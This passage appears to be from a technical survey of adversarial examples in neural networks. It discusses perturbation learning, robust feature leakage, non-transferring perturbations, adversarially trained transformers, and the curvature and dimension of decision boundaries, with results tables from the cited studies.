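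*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, a second paper by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), replaces the condition on the data with a condition on the network. If the hidden layer is wide enough, each weight barely changes during training, and almost every hidden unit stays on the same side of zero for any given input. Researchers call this lazy training. The number of hidden units must grow at least as fast as d², and also with the training time.

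Under this condition, a perturbation is parallel to a weighted sum of all the vectors yx in the training set, plus a remainder. Training examples that resemble the attacked image get more weight. The weighted sum can grow like √d while the remainder hardly grows, so in high dimensions a single perturbation can contain information about the whole training set.

For random targets and a simple loss that is linear in the score, Kumano and colleagues proved that the second network agrees with the first on a test input if three conditions hold:

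- the main part of the first network's score is above a threshold in absolute value;
- the main part of the second network's score is also above a threshold, which falls as the perturbations get larger;
- the two main parts have the same sign.

If the perturbation length grows like √d and the second network trains only on the perturbations, the scores grow in proportion to d but the thresholds do not, so a higher dimension always helps. More examples and longer training help only up to a point. If the perturbations are added to images, the second threshold also contains a term that grows with d, and offsetting it requires more examples.

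The proof holds for any data distribution, but perturbation learning may not always work, because the three conditions apply to each test input and the data determine how many inputs satisfy them. The third condition holds, for example, if the input is positively correlated with yx for nearly all training examples, or negatively for nearly all. It can fail if the correlations are split evenly between positive and negative.

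In a simulation with two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, about 100 hidden units were enough, far fewer than the theorem requires. Kumano and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it covers only shallow, wide networks. In their theory, the perturbations contain only sums of raw training inputs, whereas deep networks probably also respond to more abstract features.

### Leakage of robust features

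In *Robust Feature Leakage*, part of a published discussion of the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, Goh (2019) asked whether the new networks might have learned from robust features. An attack cannot reverse a robust feature but can shift it slightly towards the target. If the targets are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with the new labels, so even a slight shift creates a correlation.

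The linear calculation gives the same result. With random targets, an ℓ∞ attack gives every coordinate a new weight of ε sign(w_j), including the reliable coordinate in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. With fixed targets, that coordinate gets a weight of the wrong sign.

Goh measured the leakage with ten linear features taken from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. A linear model restricted to these features reached 23.5% test accuracy after training on the random-target set. After training on the fixed-target set, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% is the accuracy on restricted ImageNet. The matching figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%.

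The 23.5% is a lower bound on what a classifier could learn from leaked robust features, since nonlinear features might reveal more. It does not measure how much the networks relied on the leaked features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the original experiments, accepted the concern in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) and replied that they had designed the fixed-target set partly to rule out this explanation. Goh agreed that the fixed-target results are stronger evidence. The main evidence for useful non-robust features is therefore the 43.7% from the fixed-target set, not the higher 63.3%.

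Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also looked for useful, non-robust features in a linear model that separates trucks from frogs. Among the principal directions of the images, the less robust ones were also less useful, so none was clearly both useful and non-robust. Adding up many weak, non-robust directions did produce such a feature, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Mixing a robust, useful direction with a useless, non-robust one also produced one, which is the flaw that Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in their definition.

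The linear formula supports Engstrom and colleagues' reply that such mixtures cannot explain the results for fixed targets. In the earlier example of a useful coordinate added to a noisy one, with ε = 0.6, the new weights are −0.4 on the useful coordinate and 0.6 on the noisy one. The weight on the useful coordinate now has the wrong sign, so the new classifier does worse than chance on ordinary inputs. Goh and the original team agree that there is still no definition that separates the two kinds of feature.

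### Perturbations that carry no features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial perturbations contain nothing useful for a new network to learn. Nakkiran trained one target network and ten others on CIFAR-10, then searched for perturbations that made the target network predict the wrong class while the other ten still predicted the right one. These perturbations fooled the target network about 99% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network less than 2% of the time, compared with 52% for standard ℓ∞ perturbations and 83% for standard ℓ2 ones.

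Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table shows how often the new network classified ordinary test images correctly and how often it assigned them the shifted class.

| Perturbations in the training set | Correct class | Shifted class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
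| Non-transferring, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With perturbations that don't transfer between networks, the new network learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. Even the standard perturbations worked less well in this experiment than for Ilyas and colleagues, although its ℓ2 budget was 2.5 and theirs was 0.5.

A linear classifier trained on limited data can be vulnerable to both kinds of perturbation. Its weight vector has a part along the true weight vector and a stray part from estimation error. The standard attack moves inputs along both parts, so a new classifier can learn the true direction from the perturbations. An attack along the stray part alone, like the consistent attacks of Vilucchio and colleagues, can still fool the original classifier. But if the targets are fixed, a new classifier trained on those inputs learns the true direction with the wrong sign.

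Nakkiran also built a task in which, by any reasonable definition, the data have no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier that predicts the colour withstands ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. After a deep network had trained on 10,000 such images and fitted nearly all the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. It had been robust after one pass through the data, before it fitted the wrong labels. This vulnerability comes from overfitting, as in the boundary tilting of Tanay and Griffin.

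Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing faults such as overfitting will not make ordinary classifiers robust. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since a new network could not learn from the perturbations that did not transfer. Both sides therefore accept that the two kinds of perturbation exist. They have not established how much each contributes to the vulnerability of ordinary networks, though the standard attack clearly finds useful features.

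### Learning from another model's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the perturbations are not essential. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled, with the labels it had given them. A new network trained on these unperturbed images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

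In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits. A new network trained on the clothing pictures with those labels then recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concluded that perturbation learning is a form of distillation, in which a new model recovers an old model's features from its predictions, including wrong ones.

Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed, but noted that the copy can do well on test images only if the copied features are useful. They also argued that training a new network on an old one's predictions doesn't automatically reproduce the old one. In a linear model, the scores at d + 1 points in general position are enough to determine w and b, but a deep network is far more flexible. Nakkiran's training set is good evidence for this argument, because all its labels matched the original network's predictions and the new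 network still learned something else.

### Are non-robust features useful outside classification?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful non-robust features are when a network trains without labels. They considered contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden parts of an image; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Non-robust features were useful for ordinary classification but did poorly when transferred to these methods, while robust and natural features transferred well. They therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

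This result limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but is consistent with their experiments, because a feature can predict labels well without helping a network fill in missing pixels. In the Gaussian example, the low-variance coordinate contributes almost nothing to an input's overall appearance.

Li, Wang and colleagues also found that robust features do not guarantee robustness. Networks that learned from them by these label-free methods, without adversarial training, were still largely vulnerable to AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The partial robustness from ordinary training on the robustified set may therefore depend on training with labels.

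## Neural networks: where the linear results hold and where they stop

Perturbation learning shows that ordinary networks learn useful but non-robust features, as linear classifiers do. It does not explain why networks learn those features when robust ones are also available, or show whether a network's boundary is flat enough for the linear formulas to apply. Four recent studies bear on these questions, using networks that range from one that is exactly linear in the attacked input to deep image classifiers.

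### Why many weak features beat a few strong ones

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analysed data in which each input consists of patches, such as small squares of an image. Every class has one robust and one non-robust feature, which are perpendicular directions within a patch. A few patches contain the robust feature of the input's class with a large strength α, and the many others contain the non-robust feature with a small strength β, close to that of the noise. In a photograph of a cat, for example, the ears might fill a few patches and faint texture might fill the rest. The attacker's ℓ∞ budget ε is at least about β but far below α, so the attacker can erase the non-robust feature but not the robust one.

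The network has one layer of hidden units, each of which applies the same weights to every patch. A class's score is the sum of its units' outputs over all patches. A unit outputs zero for negative inputs, a multiple of the input's cube for small positive inputs, and a linear function of the input for large positive inputs.

A unit gives weight A to the robust feature of its class and weight B to the non-robust feature. Early in ordinary training, A and B grow at rates proportional to A²·Σα³ and B²·Σβ³, where α and β are the strengths of the two features in a patch and each sum runs over the patches that contain the feature. In a simulation with two classes, Li and Li used one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so B grows almost twice as fast from the same starting point. Its lead widens because each rate also depends on the square of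 the weight. By the time B becomes large, A has only about doubled. The network then fits the training data and the gradient shrinks, so the robust feature remains almost unlearned.

A linear classifier with the same shared weights would also favour the non-robust feature, but less completely. Its two weights would initially grow at fixed rates in the ratio 2 to 15, so it would learn some of both features. The curved part of the units' response causes the winner-takes-all outcome.

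Adversarial training begins in much the same way. Li and Li compute the attack with one gradient step. This step is small while the weights are small, so the network first learns the non-robust feature. Once B is large enough, the attack uses its full budget and erases that feature from the training inputs, and B stops growing. The attack leaves at least a fraction 1 − ε/α of the robust feature, which is 0.4 at the simulated budget of 1.2. This reduction slows the growth of A by a factor of up to 16 but doesn't stop it, so A eventually overtakes B. In the simulation, standard accuracy became perfect while robust accuracy was still zero, and robust accuracy began to rise only after about 150 of the 1,000 passes through the data.

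This agrees with the linear prediction that a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks stops relying on features weaker than the attack budget, but the mechanism differs. In the linear model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack term pushes the weights on these features to zero, while in this network they only stop growing.

The theorem's assumptions do not seem to support its other conclusion, that robust error is near zero against every ℓ∞ attack within the budget. The attack in training only lowers the score of the correct class. A stronger attacker could add 1.2 units of the other class's robust feature to all 16 patches. A network that relied on robust features would then compute the wrong class's score from 16 patches of strength 1.2 and the correct class's score from one patch of strength 2, so it would choose the wrong class. The same attack works whenever there are as many non-robust patches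 as the theory requires. The account of which feature grows does not depend on the claim about robust error.

Li and Li looked for the same pattern in image classifiers. They built two test sets with the method Ilyas and colleagues used for their robustified images. One set reproduced the internal features of an ordinary network, and the other reproduced the features of an adversarially trained network. The table shows how often newly trained networks classified each set correctly. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

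| Data and training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Non-robust set | Robust set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.6% | 0.04% | 88% | 45% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.4% | 94.4% | 39% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.7% | 0% | 92% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.3% | 45.1% | 11% | 68% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 96.8% | 0.2% | 74% | 65% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 92.0% | 58.6% | 36% | 77% |

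On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the non-robust set to about chance but raised accuracy on the robust set by only seven points. The suppression of non-robust features was therefore the larger effect, as in linear models. The labels "robust" and "non-robust" are approximate here, because an ordinary network's internal features include some robust ones.

Li and Li also perturbed CIFAR-10 images so that their features in a separate reference network resembled those of a target class. When the reference network was an ordinary one, the attack made an ordinary classifier label dogs as cats 80% of the time. With an adversarially trained reference network, it succeeded only 10% of the time. Against an adversarially trained classifier, the attack succeeded 15% of the time with the ordinary reference network and 26% with the adversarially trained one. The two kinds of classifier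 therefore differ in which features an attacker has to change, as well as in how much those features have to change.

Under ℓ2 attacks on separable data, ordinary and adversarial training of a linear model reach the same max-margin boundary, so Li and Li argue that linear theory cannot explain why ordinary training is fragile. Under ℓ∞ attacks, however, the results of the two kinds of training differ even in linear models. Unlike a linear model, a network has a loss with both robust and non-robust minima, so the path of training determines which kind it reaches.

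### A transformer that computes the robust boundary

The network that Kumano studied is much closer to a linear classifier. A transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, can learn a task from labelled examples in its input without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Kumano used a linear transformer, which leaves out the usual softmax step when it combines the examples. For any given set of examples, its score is linear in the query, the new input to be classified. The examples thus determine a weight vector w, and the linear formula for the worst ℓ2 attack on the query is exact.

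Each task consists of two Gaussian classes. All tasks share one mean μ and one covariance matrix Σ, but each applies its own random rotation to the data. The attacker perturbs only the query. To do well under attack, the transformer must infer the rotation from the clean examples and then apply the robust rule (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ in the rotated coordinates.

Kumano proved that this is possible if there are at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct variances among the directions in which μ has a component. In the construction, one layer can produce only multiples of μ. Each additional layer multiplies by the data's second-moment matrix once more, so L layers can produce combinations of μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ. The robust weight vector is always a combination of the first r of these.

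In the earlier two-coordinate Gaussian example, r is 2. One layer gives the nearest-centroid direction, and two layers can produce the best robust vector for ε = 0.3, about 3.28μ − 2.51Σμ. If all the relevant variances are equal, r is 1 and one layer is enough.

Training can find such a solution. Let T be the number of pretraining tasks and N the number of examples per task. The adversarially trained transformer with the lowest training loss has a robust error on any new task that exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times

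1/√T + 1/N.

A transformer that minimizes ordinary loss learns to compute Σ⁻¹μ, so a fixed gap remains when r is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and examples. In the two-coordinate example with ε = 0.3, that gap is 45 percentage points. In the same limit, adversarial pretraining lowers standard accuracy as much as the linear robust rule does.

These results assume that training reaches the minimum loss. Kumano proved that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps reaches this minimum when the network has two layers, r is at most 2, and the last layer has only one trainable matrix. The weight vector is then a linear function of that matrix plus a constant, so the problem is convex for the same reason that linear adversarial training is.

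Robust prediction also needs more examples, as in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Suppose μ has length proportional to √d, all variances stay between fixed limits, and the attack cancels all but a fixed amount of μ's length. Without an attack, one example is enough to come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error, but about √d examples are necessary under attack.

If d = 10,000, μ has length 100 and every variance is 1, an ℓ2 budget of 98 leaves a signal of 2 standard deviations and a best robust error of 2.3%. Averaging 100 examples gives a weight vector with a cosine of 0.995 to μ. This slight misalignment reduces the remaining signal to 1.5 standard deviations and raises the robust error to 6.6%. With a single example, the robust error is practically 100%.

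In simulations with 100 coordinates, r = 10 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, an adversarially trained ten-layer transformer almost reached the lowest possible robust error. A two-layer transformer came close, so the depth condition is sufficient but not necessary. The next table shows the effect of the number of examples after pretraining on 1,000 tasks.

| Examples per task | Ordinary: standard accuracy | Ordinary: robust accuracy | Adversarial: standard accuracy | Adversarial: robust accuracy |
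|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

More examples made the ordinary transformer more accurate but less robust, presumably because they let it follow the fragile rule Σ⁻¹μ more closely. Its robust accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 to 16 points in the last two rows.

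Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with the usual softmax step on photographs reduced to their principal components, and tested them on classes absent from pretraining. On the Caltech-256 dataset, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and standard accuracy fell by 10.4 points. The proofs do not cover these networks. They also require every task to share the same mean and covariance up to rotation, so they provide little information about tasks that differ in kind from the pretraining ones.

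### How curved the boundary is

Deep image classifiers have no such linear formula, but researchers can measure how far their decision boundaries are from flat. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, a team at the University of Tübingen measured this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they found the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction, then searched for the shortest one perpendicular to it, then for the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on.

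For a two-class linear classifier, this search would end after one step, because every direction perpendicular to w is parallel to the boundary. A ten-class linear classifier has nine boundaries around each class, so the search would find at most nine directions, ignoring the limits on pixel values. In the networks, it found 50 directions for every image and stopped there only to limit computation.

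The table shows how many of the 100 images changed class when perturbed by a given ℓ2 length along the first, second and tenth directions. Both networks were ResNet-50s, a common deep design, and the team trained the robust one against perturbations of size 0.5.

| ℓ2 length | Ordinary: 1st | Ordinary: 2nd | Ordinary: 10th | Adversarial: 1st | Adversarial: 2nd | Adversarial: 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
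| 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 89 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 19 |

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the images in every direction in the table, as the linear theory predicts for the nearest direction. It also increased the first direction's advantage over the second. At length 0.5, perturbations along the first direction fooled the robust network on four times as many images as those along the second. For the ordinary network at length 0.1, the ratio was only 1.4. The robust network is more like a linear classifier in this respect, but its many other adversarial directions still have no linear counterpart.

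To check what happens between these directions, the team also sampled 100 random directions in the space spanned by the first m of them and searched for the boundary along each. The average distance to the boundary grew smoothly as m rose to 50, with most of the growth in the first few dimensions. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets or on thin spikes of the boundary. The averages include only boundary points with valid pixel values. At least 40% of the sampled directions led to such a point for the ordinary network, and at least 60% did for the robust one.

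Curvature is how quickly a boundary bends. Along a given direction, it equals one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. A boundary in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, each for a different perpendicular direction along the boundary. The team measured them for 50 images, using networks with smooth hidden units because rectified linear units produce boundaries made of flat pieces. They tested their formula on spheres, where every principal curvature must equal one over the radius. Two formulas from earlier work were wrong there, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

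Every measured boundary point had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images. Curvature was greater within the adversarial directions than within random ones, and so was the difference between the two kinds of training. The training method mattered more than the network's design or test accuracy. A larger network and networks trained on MNIST showed mostly the same trends, although on MNIST the search found fewer than 30 adversarial directions for over 95% of the images.

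Flatness and distance are separate properties, since a flat boundary can pass very close to an input, as tilted linear boundaries do. The linear theory explains why adversarial training increases the distance between inputs and the boundary, but it can't predict the loss of curvature, because a linear boundary has no curvature.

### The dimension of a class's accepted inputs

The other three studies are about the boundary or the weights. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network accepts as members of a class, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. They counted an image as accepted if the network gave the class a probability above 90%, whether or not the image looked like anything to a person.

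To sample this set, they started from images of random noise. They changed each one step by step to raise the class probability, kept all pixel values between 0 and 1, and stopped when the probability passed 90%. They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

The first estimate equals the number of directions if all variances are the same, and 1 if a single direction contains all the variance. The second compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are more alike in higher dimensions. It gives only a lower bound, because the number of samples needed for an accurate value grows exponentially with the dimension.

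| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Real images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |

Across 18 networks, the dimension was lower for those with higher robust accuracy, although none had been trained to reduce it. On ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 pixel values each, an ordinary network had a participation ratio above 130,000, compared with about 20 for real images of a class. Salvatore and colleagues found similarly high values for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, even when the text was gibberish.

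One proposed explanation for adversarial examples is high dimension, because a set that extends in almost every direction passes close to any image. A d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a cube of D dimensions illustrates this. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. For D = 3,072, (D − d)/6 falls from about 510 at d = 10 to 2 at d = 3,060. In the networks, the squared distance from random noise to the accepted set also fell, from about 600 for the sets with the lowest dimension to nearly zero for those with the highest. Distances from real images were slightly shorter and also fell as dimension rose.

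A linear classifier doesn't fit this explanation. The sampling procedure would shift each noise image along w until it reached the required score. The samples would then vary equally in every direction except w, so their participation ratio would be about 3,071 whether the boundary was robust or fragile. Tanay and Griffin's half-noise classifier, for example, is robust but accepts a set of almost full dimension. Robustness therefore doesn't require low dimension in general, and the correlation across networks must come from something that linear models lack.

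Part of the correlation may also come from the measurement, because distance and estimated dimension are not measured independently. If a network's probability varies continuously with the input, a small enough change to any accepted image gives another accepted image, so the set has full dimension in the strict sense. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the samples spread, which depends on where the sampling starts. Random noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a short step from almost any noise image leads into the accepted set, the samples keep the spread of the noise, and the estimated dimension is high.

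The relation to robustness is also far from proportional. One network had reached 43% robust accuracy, but its samples looked like noise and its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 across classes, so some classes still took up nearly the whole space. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, three classes had ratios of 140 or less, and some of their samples were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. A linear classifier could not produce such varied images, because each of its samples is the original noise plus a multiple of one fixed pattern, w.
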